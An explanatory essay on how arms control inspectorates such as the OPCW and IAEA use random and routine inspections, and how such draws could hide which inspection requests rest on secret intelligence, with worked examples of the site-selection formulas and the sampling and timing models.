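# Using random and routine inspections to hide which requests rest on intelligence

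## What an inspection request gives away, and how chance could hide it

Arms control treaties often allow inspectors into a state to check that it is keeping its promises. Inspectors can visit only some of the places where a violation might happen, and the inspected state, or host, sees which ones are chosen. If a choice rests on secret information, the visit may reveal to the host that the information exists, and sometimes who supplied it. Inspectors can partly hide this by also visiting places chosen at random or as a matter of routine, so that a visit based on secret information can pass for one of those. Most of the practical experience comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material and facilities. A state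 that tested a rival's AI models would face the same problem, because the test questions could reveal what the testers already knew.

Suppose a state has reported four hundred chemical plants to an international inspectorate. One is a small plant outside a provincial town, with thirty employees, and no inspector has asked to see it in fifteen years. An engineer from the plant drives across the border and tells a foreign intelligence service that the night shift makes an ingredient of nerve agent. A week later the inspectorate asks for the plant by name. The host's security officers know which plant the inspectors picked, when they asked, and who went missing the week before. If the inspectors then walk straight to a storeroom where the engineer never worked, the officers can work out that a colleague, who is still at the plant, told him what was in it.

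The engineer's account is a tip, meaning secret information from a spy, an intercept or a satellite that points to a particular place or activity. The inspectorate in the story lacked cover, an ordinary explanation for the inspection that keeps the host from concluding that a tip prompted it. This endangers the colleague and also lets the host learn roughly how much the foreign service knows and, from the plants nobody asked to inspect, what it may have missed. If the tip had come from a satellite, the host could start moving material under a roof.

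Intelligence services could avoid this by never letting inspectors act on a tip, but then they would lose a good way to check whether it is true. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council pictures of supposed decontamination trucks at a presumed Iraqi chemical weapons site. According to *On-Site Inspections*, an Arms Control Association research paper, they were probably water trucks, and inspectors had already seen them up close there.

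### Routine inspections and challenge inspections

How much a request reveals depends first on what the treaty requires inspectors to claim when they make it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, member states must report the plants and activities that involve certain listed chemicals. A declared site is one the host has reported under a treaty. Any other site is undeclared, either because the treaty does not require the host to report it or because the host is hiding it.

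Inspectors visit declared sites routinely, on an agreed schedule or quota, to check that the host's reports are accurate. These inspections require no suspicion and imply no accusation. They are also common. By September 2019 the OPCW had carried out 4,007 inspections of industrial plants in more than 80 countries and was carrying out another 241 each year, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2019), a background paper for a UN conference on the Middle East.

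In a challenge inspection, one member state demands that another be inspected at short notice over a stated concern about compliance. Inspectors can go to places that the host never declared. The host has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council, the smaller body of member states that supervises its work, vote to stop it.

The stated concern makes the demand both revealing and hostile. The host learns from a single request that someone suspects it, what they suspect, and where. It can then ask how the other state got the idea. In the invented case, the security officers had to piece that question together from a date and a missing engineer. Because the demand goes through an international body, the host also has to answer an accusation in front of other governments, including some of its friends.

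Other treaties require more from the accuser. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), "no agreement permits mere 'fishing expeditions'", and the requesting party has to connect its suspicion to something the treaty governs. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, a state that wants an on-site inspection would have to produce evidence, some of it possibly quite sensitive, and persuade 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. If it failed, it might have to pay for the preparations, temporarily lose the right to request inspections, and lose its eligibility for the council. A government whose only evidence came from one good informer would have to either make a weak case or reveal information that points to him.

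Inspectors can sometimes reach undeclared places without cover, because the host wants them there. The OPCW (2026) reported to its Council that a team spent three days in January 2026 at a Syrian military base that held undeclared items. The organisation had asked the Syrian authorities beforehand to keep the items safe where they were, and it waited for them to confirm that the team could travel safely. Inspectors need cover when the host would use such a warning to clean up the site or hunt for the source.

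### An instrument that no state has used

No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The latest explicit confirmation is the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025), which records no request since 1997. The organisation still keeps inspectors ready. In May 2025 it ran an exercise in Slovakia with live chemical agents, built around complex scenarios such as challenge inspections.

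On the available evidence, that record has held since then. In July 2026 the United States told the Executive Council that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in 2024, and called for immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). A demand in a speech does not trigger the treaty's procedures. That autumn eighteen specialists in chemical weapons and non-proliferation still listed a challenge inspection as an option for the OPCW, along with an investigation of alleged use and a technical assistance mission, according to the newspaper Al Bayan's *اتهامات «الكيماوي» تلاحق الجيش السوداني.. والضغوط تتجه نحو لاهاي*.

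By late November there had been only requests for clarification, a milder step under the Convention. The National reported in *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) that Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's Director-General, had told member states that nobody had given her staff detailed information about the allegations. She urged them to share evidence, confidentially if necessary. Britain, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, asked Sudan to complete a national investigation and share the findings, although Washington had already said such an inquiry could not replace independent verification.

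The need to protect sources may explain some of this reluctance, but there must be other causes too. Sudan held a seat on the Executive Council while it faced the allegations, so any state that presented its evidence to the Council would also have shown it to Sudan. But newspapers had by then described photographs, videos and messages from inside the alleged weapons programme. A government could have built a fair part of its case on that published material without revealing any secrets of its own, and none did.

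One reason states avoid requesting challenge inspections is that they have found gentler substitutes. The OPCW lists special missions over the past decade in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, all outside the challenge procedure. Habit probably matters too. After the April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, which killed about 43 people, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still called such a request "uncharted territory".

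Inspectors have carried out thousands of routine inspections, but the procedure meant for investigating suspicions has not been used. A state that holds a tip about a declared plant therefore has a reason to want inspectors to go there on a routine visit.

### Why inspectors choose at random

Inspectorates had reasons to choose inspections at random long before anyone needed to hide a tip, and those reasons explain why random selection is available for that purpose.

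Deterrence is the most familiar reason to choose inspections at random. Suppose the inspectorate in the invented case can afford forty visits a year. If it published the forty names in January, the managers of the other 360 plants could break the rules all year without fear of a visit. If it draws the names by lot and keeps them secret, every manager faces a one-in-ten chance of inspection. According to *On-Site Inspections*, Iraq apparently held back from certain illegal weapons programmes because it feared that inspectors would catch it, though the paper concedes that nobody can quantify the effect.

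Sampling also saves effort. If cheating is going on at ten plants out of a hundred, ten random visits will include at least one of those plants about two times in three. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied a harder version of this problem for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His inspector may examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban, and the other side may tamper with the stock being sampled to make detection less likely.

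Choosing plants by lottery is also more tactful, because neither a plant's manager nor his government has reason to feel insulted. An inspectorate that chose plants by its own judgement would have to defend each choice, and over the years hosts would start comparing how many visits they and their neighbours received.

Hiding tips is a separate purpose, and it depends on what the host believes about the selection. Places with a tip against them enter the same selection as places without one, under the same rules, and the places without a tip have a real chance of being chosen. A visit then has two possible explanations, so the host cannot take it alone as proof of a tip.

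If the inspectorate in the invented case draws forty of the four hundred plants at random each year, the small works has a one-in-ten chance of a visit, with or without the engineer. Its fifteen years without an inspector would be unremarkable, since a plant with those odds has about one chance in five of going that long without a visit. The security officers will still notice the date and may well suspect the truth, but they can no longer be certain, as they were when the inspectorate had no other reason to ask for that plant.

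Using random inspections as cover is more demanding than using them for deterrence or sampling. Deterrence still works if a manager thinks the inspectors are acting on secret knowledge, and he may behave better as a result, but cover fails as soon as he thinks so. The host has to believe that plants with no tip against them really are inspected. The surest way to achieve that is to inspect many of them, which takes up inspectors' time at sites that nobody suspects.

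A fair lottery also creates a problem for the state that holds the tip, because it will miss the small plant in nine years out of ten. The tip is of little use unless it raises the plant's chance of selection, but the more it raises that chance, the more the host can infer from a visit. A draw among declared sites also gives no cover for a visit to an undeclared shed, since the draw could not have selected it.

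### Is concealment a documented aim?

*On-Site Inspections* urges governments to give inspection bodies more timely intelligence, and argues that it should be possible to help inspectors know where to look "while protecting sensitive sources and methods". The paper does not propose a way to do this or connect source protection with random selection. The Foreign Service Journal's remark about sensitive evidence under the test-ban treaty also identifies the difficulty without offering a solution.

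The idea that a random draw can hide which requests rest on intelligence is an inference from how such draws work. The OPCW's papers on choosing industrial plants discuss targeting, deterrence and geographical balance. Those aims are enough to explain the draw, and it would be wrong to read a hidden purpose into the papers.

Their silence is also only weak evidence that no such aim existed, because an inspectorate would have good reason to keep it quiet. Hosts have long feared that inspection is a cover for spying. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, compared the Americans who wanted inspections to a cat that promises to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors in Iraq before the 2003 war, said in 2000 that he would throw out any member of his staff whom he found working for "other agencies". An inspectorate that announced that its lottery also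 served to disguise intelligence leads would confirm this fear and weaken the disguise. It remains unknown whether any inspectorate has adopted a random draw partly for this purpose.

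## Drawing up the pool and the weights: chemical industry inspections

The OPCW already uses a random draw to choose among most of the chemical sites open to routine inspection, and this draw could hide which inspections were prompted by a tip. The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 holds those with little or no use outside weapons, Schedule 2 those with small-scale legitimate uses, and Schedule 3 those that industry uses in bulk. Thousands of other sites, which the treaty calls "other chemical production facilities", make organic chemicals that are on none of these lists. Inspectors visit them because some could also make ingredients for weapons.

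At the end of 2024, 4,441 of these sites in 80 countries were above the size at which inspections start (OPCW, 2025). Inspectors visited 137 of them that year, or 3%, compared with 39% of Schedule 1 facilities. At that rate, a site would be inspected about once every 32 years on average.

A pool is the list of sites from which inspectors draw, and in a weighted draw some sites are more likely to be chosen than others. A site's baseline rate is the chance that inspectors visit it in a given period when there is no tip about it. The lower that rate, the more a visit will surprise the host. The draw's ability to hide which visits rest on intelligence therefore depends on how the OPCW fills the pool and sets the weights.

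### What the treaty requires

Paragraph 11 of Part IX of the Convention's Verification Annex requires the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, to "randomly select plant sites for inspection through appropriate mechanisms". The Secretariat must weigh three factors: an equitable geographical spread, what it knows about each site and the work done there, and proposals from member states. Members have not agreed how such proposals should work, so the Secretariat leaves proposals out of the draw.

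The annex also limits each site to two visits a year. A country's yearly limit is three visits plus 5% of the number of its declared Schedule 3 and other sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 20 such sites can therefore receive four visits, and one with 340 can receive 20. The invented inspectorate that visited forty of a country's four hundred plants each year would make twice as many visits as the Convention allows. At the limit of 20, the average plant's yearly chance of a visit would fall from one in ten to one in twenty. In a country with a thousand plants, it could not exceed one in fifty.

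### From drawing countries to drawing sites

The OPCW began inspecting these sites in April 2000, using a two-step draw that picked a country and then a site within it. Sengupta and Hassan write in *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that every country had the same chance in the first step from 2002 to 2007. A country with three sites was as likely to be drawn as one with six hundred, so each of its sites was on average two hundred times as likely to be inspected as a site in the larger group.

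Members disagreed about how much weight to give the number of sites in a country. In May 2007, the Director-General announced an interim rule while talks continued. From January 2008, the Secretariat drew sites directly, in one step. Each site's chance of selection depended partly on how many sites its country had and partly on a score for its relevance to the Convention's purpose.

Governments then asked for more visits to the most relevant sites. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out a new method, which took effect in January 2012. The new method kept the one-step draw and the separate pool for sites that inspectors had already visited, but split the pool of unvisited sites into three.

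Each year the Secretariat ranks each country's unvisited sites by score. The top third goes into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the bottom third into pool C. The Secretariat then merges the A pools of all countries into one, and does the same for B and C. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into pool D.

Some of the year's inspections are repeat visits to sites from pool D. Of the rest, 85% go to sites from pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C. The Secretariat arrived at these shares by simulation and described them as a balance between targeting and deterrence. Pools A, B and C are about the same size, so a site in pool A is on average about seventeen times as likely to be selected as one in pool C.

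*Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015), a presentation by two OPCW officials, describes the steps of the draw. Staff check the declarations, run several trial selections and correct any errors they find. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the program that makes the official selection. For 2015 the OPCW had 169 inspections to allot among 4,278 sites, and it reserved 34 of those inspections for repeat visits. Based on the published shares, about 115 of the other 135 would have gone to sites in pool A and about 7 to sites in pool C.

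The Secretariat selects the sites before the year begins. It chose those for 2022 on 5 November 2021, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). A tip that arrived in January 2022 would have come too late to influence the draw.

The OPCW has adjusted the method since 2012 but apparently not replaced it. The share of repeat visits rose from 5% in 2011 to 20% in 2015. Under a rule from 2014, a site inspected under one part of the industry rules counts as already inspected under the others, so it should be selected less often. A change in 2019 made a site less likely to be selected again soon after a visit. Members were still discussing the method's performance in 2024. The latest entries in the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, which runs to early November 2026, include no new method.

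### How a site gets its score

The relevance score, called A15, is the product of five factors:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

The table shows the calculation for two invented sites. The large one has four plants, makes 5,000 tonnes a year, works with phosphorus and belongs to the top product group. The small one has a single plant and makes 500 tonnes a year of an ordinary product. Inspectors have never visited either.

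| Factor | What it measures | Values | Large site | Small site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N^1.5 | Plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals | Number of plants to the power 1.5 | 8 | 1 |
| M | Yearly production | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000; 1 for 10,000 or more | 3 | 1 |
| G | Main product group | 1, 3 or 7 | 7 | 1 |
| P | Chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 7 if at least one plant makes them; otherwise 1 | 7 | 1 |
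| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years; otherwise the years since the last one, divided by ten | 1 | 1 |
| **A15** | | | **1,176** | **1** |

Phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine count for so much because nerve agents and mustard gas contain one or more of them. The Secretariat based the values for the product groups on which sites its inspectors had found to be relevant. The group codes appear to follow the United Nations' trade classification, in which the highest-scoring codes include those for medicines and pesticides. Together these two factors can multiply a score by 49.

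Size counts for less. A site that makes 10,000 tonnes or more gets the same M as one that makes 300, presumably because a plant built for bulk output is harder to convert to making small batches of something illegal. A recent visit lowers the score sharply. If inspectors had visited the large site two years before, its A would be 0.2 and its score about 235.

Apart from the date of the last visit, all these figures come from the host's own declarations. A host that left the phosphorus work out of its declaration would cut the large site's score from 1,176 to 168, and might move it into a lower pool. Honest mistakes distort the selection too. In 2024, because of errors in declarations, inspectors travelled to three sites that did not qualify for inspection.

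### From a score to a chance

Within each pool, half of a site's chance comes from geography and half from relevance. For geography, a country gets one point plus half the square root of the number of its sites in the pool. The Secretariat works out the country's share of all countries' points and divides that share equally among its sites. For relevance, a country gets one point plus half the square root of its sites' total score, and the Secretariat divides the resulting share in proportion to each site's own score. The chance that a site comes up in a single draw is the average of the two:

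chance = ½ × (geographical share ÷ number of sites + relevance share × site's score ÷ total score)

Suppose pool A holds sites from only two countries. The small country has four sites with a total score of 100, and the large country has a hundred sites with a total score of 10,000. For geography, the small country gets 2 points and the large one gets 6, so the large country gets only three times the points for 25 times as many sites. For relevance, the small country gets 6 points and the large one gets 51.

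If the site that scored 1,176 were in the large country, it would have a 5.6% chance in each draw. A site that scored 21 would have a chance of about 0.5% there. If that second site were instead one of the small country's four, its chance would be 4.2%, or about nine times as high. Real pools contain many more countries and the chances per draw are much smaller, but the square roots still mean that two identical sites in different countries can have very different baseline rates.

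### What the draw has produced

The method steers inspectors towards relevant sites. In the selection for 2022, sites that scored 100 or more made up 22% of all inspectable sites but 40% of the planned inspections, according to an OPCW report. That 40% was well below the 54% that the Secretariat had predicted in 2011. The selection contained 162 sites, although the budget covered only 110. Two sentences in the report state that the method favoured low-scoring sites, but the report's own figures show the opposite.

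Most of this steering comes from the division into pools. The median score was 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C, and roughly 70% of all inspections went to pool A. Within pool A, the score had little effect on selection. Sites that scored 100 or more made up 37% of the pool and 42% of the sites selected from it, while sites that scored less than 10 made up 14% of the pool and 25% of those selected.

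The geographical half of the formula probably explains this. In a country with little advanced chemistry, ordinary sites can reach the top third, and if the country is small, each of them gets a large share of the geographical points. Within any one country, though, a site's chance rises linearly with its score. A host that wonders why inspectors came to one of its sites rather than another would be comparing sites within its own country.

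Countries with 105 to 160 sites were due to receive between two and nine inspections in 2022, so a government in that group could not conclude much from one or two extra visits. Some countries reached the treaty's limit, and the Secretariat passed their surplus inspections to other countries in the order of the draw.

By the 2022 selection, three quarters of the 79 countries with inspectable sites had few or none that inspectors had never seen. The Secretariat expected another 15 to reach that point within a few years, leaving only four or five with large numbers of unseen sites. In the other countries, almost every visit will be a repeat. Since 2019 the draw has rarely sent inspectors back to a site soon after an inspection, so if a tip concerned a site they had seen the year before, the draw would be a poor explanation for their return.

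The total number of inspections also matters, because fewer visits mean a lower baseline rate for nearly every site. The yearly number of industry inspections of all kinds fell from 241 in 2019 to about 80 in both 2020 and 2021, and had recovered only to 200 by 2024. Inspectors made 200 visits again in 2025, 130 of them to other chemical production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

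The OPCW's budget decision (2025) approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India regretted the lower figure and argued that the organisation could manage 241 within the same budget limit. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that the Secretariat might not complete even the 210 because of worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

### Testing the square-root rule

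The square root began as a compromise between governments, and Sengupta and Hassan tested whether it also made sense as a way to catch violators. They looked only at the geographical half of the formula. They measured success by the expected number of countries in which inspectors would detect at least one violation. A second detection in the same country did not count, because they reasoned that the first would already lead to closer inspection there.

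They assumed that an inspection at any site has the same small chance of detecting a violation, and applied several rules for selecting countries to the number of sites in each of 77 countries at the end of 2006. With 100 inspections a year and a 1% chance of detection in each, giving every country an equal chance of selection would expose violations in an expected 0.949 countries. The OPCW's rule would do so in 0.978, and the best possible rule in 0.982.

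Under the best rule, a country's chance rises with its number of sites up to 340, where the treaty's limit reaches 20 inspections, and then stays level. Without the limit, an equal chance for every country would do best on this measure, because spreading the visits evenly avoids wasting them on second detections. Equal chances do badly in the test because small countries soon reach their limit of three or four visits, and the model treats any further draws as lost. In practice the Secretariat gives those inspections to other countries, so the test probably overstates the advantage of the square root.

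The assumption that violations are equally likely everywhere is also hard to check. Inspectors made 521 visits to these sites between April 2000 and the end of 2007 and detected no violations. Of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, 11 raised issues that needed further attention, and 108 led inspectors to recommend that the host add information to its declarations.

The rules differ by only about three hundredths of a country a year. An inspectorate could therefore change the geographical weights a good deal, to satisfy governments or to provide better cover, and lose little by this measure.

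### What a host can work out

The OPCW has published the formula, the shares for each pool and reports on the results. A host also knows what it declared about its sites and when inspectors last came. It can therefore calculate every site's score, sort its sites into the four pools as the Secretariat does, and see which are most likely to be selected. To turn that ranking into percentages, it needs the other countries' totals, which it can only estimate. But the OPCW has published numbers of sites by country, and the budget gives the number of inspections, so any competent official could work out a rough figure.

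The security officers in the invented case could do this for the small plant outside the provincial town. On paper it has one production unit, a modest output and an ordinary product, so it scores 1 and belongs in pool C. Suppose inspectors had never visited any of the country's four hundred plants and now made ten first visits a year, divided among the pools in the usual shares. Pool C would receive one visit every two years. With about 133 plants in that pool, the small plant could expect a visit once in roughly 270 years.

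A plant in pool A of the same country would have about a one in sixteen chance of inspection each year, and more if its score was high. Inspectors could act on a tip about a large pesticide works without surprising anyone, because the works was always likely to be visited. The published weights give the least cover to tips about small, unremarkable plants, and a government hiding illegal production would have good reason to choose one of those.

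## Choosing the time and place without warning: nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors rarely surprise a host by where they go, because most countries have far fewer nuclear facilities than chemical plants and inspectors return to the important ones every year. The IAEA relies mainly on surprise timing. It randomly chooses when to visit and which items to measure, and less often which facility to inspect. A tip about an enrichment plant that inspectors already visit every month is therefore much easier to hide than one about the small chemical works, which could expect a visit once in 270 years.

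### What the standard agreement allows

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards. Under safeguards, the IAEA uses accounts, measurements and inspections to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The states' agreements follow INFCIRC/153, a model text from the early 1970s that is reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *IAEA Safeguards* (2026).

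Paragraph 83 requires the IAEA to give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at facilities that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week's notice at most other facilities. The notice names the inspectors, the facility and the period of the visit. Paragraph 84 allows the IAEA to carry out "a portion of the routine inspections" without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". The IAEA must still take account of the operator's work programme and, where practicable, tell the host the general periods in which it expects to come.

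Under that wording, the IAEA can arrive unannounced only if it selects the inspection at random. A visit on a date supplied by an informer would not be random. The IAEA could perhaps stay within the text by letting a tip raise one date's chance in a random draw, but the model agreement contains no procedure for this.

Other paragraphs limit how far inspectors could adjust the schedule to follow up a tip. A facility with very little nuclear material gets at most one routine inspection a year, and a reactor gets at most 50 inspector-days a year. A host that thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on one facility can demand consultations. On routine inspections, inspectors may enter only the "strategic points" that the IAEA and the host agreed on in advance. Even if they arrive unannounced and surprise the operator, they cannot enter a storeroom that is not on the list.

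### Drawing the items

Inside a facility, inspectors choose by lot which containers to measure. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, a study from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, give the standard IAEA formula for the size of the sample:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/m))

N is the number of items in the group, β is the risk inspectors will accept of missing a diversion, and m is the number of items the host would have to falsify to divert a worrying amount. Suppose a store holds 200 cylinders and diverting that amount would require falsifying ten of them. Inspectors who accept a 5% chance of missing the diversion must measure about 52 cylinders. If they accept a 50% chance, 14 are enough.

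The IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95% for the most sensitive material, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). For low-enriched uranium, which fuels ordinary power reactors, Boyer and colleagues give a goal of 50%.

A large sample also helps hide a tip. If inspectors measure 52 of 200 cylinders, each has about a one in four chance of being selected at random. Inspectors who had heard about one cylinder could include it without surprising anyone, provided it was in the group they were sampling. With a sample of 14, its chance would be only 7%.

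### Unannounced access to centrifuge halls

Governments first formally adopted random inspections for uranium enrichment plants. These plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Many do this by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges called cascades. The same machines can make reactor fuel or, with different piping or more passes, material for a bomb. Inspectors want to see the cascade halls, but this could reveal the design of the machines, which operators want to protect.

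Between 1980 and 1983, the IAEA, its European counterpart Euratom and six governments with an interest in the technology negotiated a compromise called limited-frequency unannounced access. Under it, an operator must let inspectors into the cascade halls within two hours of a request. Inspectors can make the request during an announced inspection of the rest of the plant or arrive without warning on a random date.

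Under the agreement, small and moderate-sized plants were expected to receive 4 to 12 visits a year inside the halls and 12 to 15 outside them. The number of visits inside depended on how long an operator would need to convert the cascades and make a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA sets at 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Boyer and colleagues report that by 2006 the IAEA was making 6 to 10 unannounced visits a year to each plant in addition to its scheduled inspections.

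These visits would be good at hiding a tip about timing. If inspectors enter the halls on eight random dates a year, about one week in seven will include a visit by chance. If an intelligence service learned that a suspicious delivery was due next Tuesday, it might want inspectors there on Wednesday, and the operator would have seen equally sudden visits before. But most fears about centrifuges concern undeclared plants, and here too a random draw among declared sites can't hide the reason for visiting an undeclared one.

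### Random dates at fuel plants

Factories that make reactor fuel pose a different difficulty. Material keeps moving through them, so inspectors who come once a month see only what is on site that day. In 1984, Brookhaven researchers proposed that the operator report each container to a "mailbox", originally a tamper-resistant computer, before knowing whether an inspection would follow, and then keep the container on site for an agreed time. Inspectors would arrive on a random date and compare the containers with the reports, which the operator could no longer change.

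*A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, by Sanborn and Lu, describes three field trials. At a General Electric plant in the United States in 1989 and 1990, inspectors came at two hours' notice, but there was no proper mailbox and the IAEA could not meet its goal of verifying all the flows. A Westinghouse plant added the mailbox in 1993 and received eight random inspections in about six months. That trial went well, except that a few items arrived and left before anyone could check them.

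In the third trial, at the ABB Atom plant in Sweden in 1995 and 1996, inspectors reached the process area within 30 minutes. They had access to almost all the material in the plant, and the operator reported a week ahead. The organisers judged the method cheap and effective, and the operator liked it too. But the organisers also found that a lack of resources kept the chance of detecting defects too low, and that the operator could have substituted material from one customer's batch for another's.

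Short-notice random inspections are now widely used at fuel fabrication plants, according to the IAEA's guide for member states (2014). Operators usually report every day and hold material for one to three working days. Inspectors typically give less than 48 or 24 hours' notice.

Boyer and colleagues wanted to extend the method to centrifuge plants. They calculated how long an operator would have to hold each cylinder to give inspectors an even chance of detecting a diversion. The holding time would be 32 days with 6 random inspections a year, 20 days with 10, 14 days with 14 and 11 days with 18. Operators dislike long holding times and the IAEA dislikes extra trips, so they settled on 10 to 14 inspections a year.

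Surprise also depends on how inspectors travel. Whitlock, Renis and colleagues (2021), in *Impact Of Covid-19 Restrictions On Implementation Of Random And Unannounced Safeguards Activities*, describe how the pandemic closed borders, stopped flights and brought in quarantine. If an inspector must spend two weeks in a hotel before visiting a plant, the host has two weeks' warning. Even in normal times, when the IAEA gives notice of an inspection under paragraph 83 and the inspectors are coming from abroad, the notice must include the place and time of their arrival.

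### Reactors, and drawing the facility itself

At power reactors the main concern is spent fuel, which contains plutonium. Inspectors used to check it about every three months. In states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity, the IAEA applies integrated safeguards, which allow it to replace many of those fixed visits with random interim inspections, held between the yearly stocktakings. Japan came under this system in 2004 and Canada soon afterwards.

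Because there are now fewer inspections than reactors, a random draw decides the place as well as the date. Suppose a country has 30 reactors that each used to receive three interim inspections a year, or 90 in all. If the IAEA instead makes ten random inspections a year, each at a different reactor, every reactor has a one in three chance of being inspected. A visit to any of them would be unremarkable, and the IAEA would make 80 fewer inspections a year.

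According to the IAEA guide, inspectors in one country once had to be present throughout every transfer of spent fuel to dry storage, and to wait for days or weeks if the equipment broke down. The IAEA replaced this constant presence with cameras, mailbox reports and unannounced visits. For these visits, inspectors may arrive at the gate with just a letter. Some governments had to change laws that required an official to attend every inspection, because the official might be hours away.

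Drawing facilities by lot was controversial for a long time, as Sanborn and Lu show. The IAEA had understood equal treatment to mean that it should inspect every facility of a given type in the same way. When it asked a group of consultants about random selection in 1991, they accepted the statistics but worried about keeping the plans secret and about inspectors' morale. They also asked what the IAEA should report about a facility it had not selected, since it could hardly certify that it had met its goals there.

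Travelling to a facility and calibrating instruments takes time, however little the inspectors then measure. A 1988 study therefore concluded that inspecting a random selection of facilities thoroughly could detect more than inspecting all of them lightly. Inspecting every facility on a known schedule also makes it harder to hide that a visit was prompted by a tip, because any visit outside the schedule looks odd.

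### Planning the dates

How many random visits are enough? Boyer and colleagues worked through a plant whose operator secretly uses a fifth of its capacity to enrich uranium that he has not reported. He would need 19 days to make a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA sets at 75 kilograms of uranium-235. He stops work during the 14-day annual stocktaking, when he knows that inspectors will come, so 351 days remain. If inspectors make r visits on random days, and any visit during the 19 days exposes him, the chance of detection is:

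P = 1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

Thirteen visits bring this to just over 50%. Cheating more slowly would not help him, because if he used only a tenth of the capacity, he would need about 37 days and seven visits would be enough.

The formula treats each date as independent of the others, and other schedules change the chance of detection. Thirteen visits exactly 27 days apart would detect nothing, because the operator could fit his 19 days between two of them. Inspectors could instead divide the 351 days into 13 blocks of 27 days and visit on one randomly chosen date in each. An operator who fixed his plans in January would then face a chance of detection between 58% and 70%, higher than with independent dates. But if he knew about the blocks, he could wait until inspectors came in the first eight days of one and then work for 19 days with no risk of a visit. He would almost certainly get such an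 opportunity during the year.

Researchers had already disagreed in the early 1990s over whether to assume that a thief decides in advance when to steal. Canty and Avenhaus, whose work Sanborn and Lu review, assumed that he chose the time before the year began. They found that random inspections at a spent fuel store would discover a theft sooner on average than regular ones. Sanborn assumed that the thief could wait and watch the inspections first, and found that a wide class of random schedules then had no advantage over regular ones.

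When he asked instead how likely inspectors were to discover the theft in time, the best plan was to divide the year into periods, each as long as the permitted delay, and make an inspection equally likely at the end of each one. In a conference abstract, Krieger counts about 64 possible models. They differ in whether inspectors can come at any moment or only on set dates, whether the players revise their plans as they go, whether measurements can be wrong, and whether the cheat wants to delay detection as long as possible or only to avoid it until a critical moment has passed.

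In *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2021) offer the IAEA a way to choose between inspection schedules. They assume that inspectors come on random dates and times at short notice, and that misuse of a facility leaves signs for a limited number of days. For any schedule, they derive the chance that a facility is inspected at least once in a year and the chance that inspectors detect misuse before the signs disappear. They present four example schedules and a software prototype, TRIPS.

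The IAEA may set conditions on its inspection schedule, such as a limit on the number of inspections or the greatest possible unpredictability. If it sets none, their rule is that it should choose the schedule with the highest chance of detection. Finding that schedule is hard because the planner has to compare whole sets of rules rather than adjust a single number.

An inspectorate that wanted to hide which visits followed tips would have to insist on an unpredictable schedule, even if that somewhat lowered its chance of detecting violations. Under the block schedule, a second visit within the same 27 days would break the pattern, and an operator who knew the rule would ask why. If every day carried the same chance of a visit, regardless of when inspectors last came, no date would look unusual. With an average of 13 visits in 351 days, the daily chance would be about 4%, and the chance of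 detecting the 19-day run would still be about half. However, the number of visits would vary from year to year, which operators and budget officers dislike.

### The reason in the notice

Choosing dates at random does not extend inspectors' access beyond the buildings their routine rights cover. The Additional Protocol (model text INFCIRC/540, 1997) gives them wider rights in states that accept it. Those states describe every building on each nuclear site and supply a map. The IAEA can then request complementary access, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors who are already on the site for another purpose need to give only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

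The notice must be in writing and specify the reasons for access and the planned activities. How much it reveals depends on the location. Under Articles 4 and 5, inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site, and certain other declared locations such as uranium mines, "on a selective basis" to check for undeclared material or activity. They do not have to claim that anything is wrong. To visit any other location, including one the host never declared, they must be trying to resolve a question about the host's declarations or an inconsistency in them.

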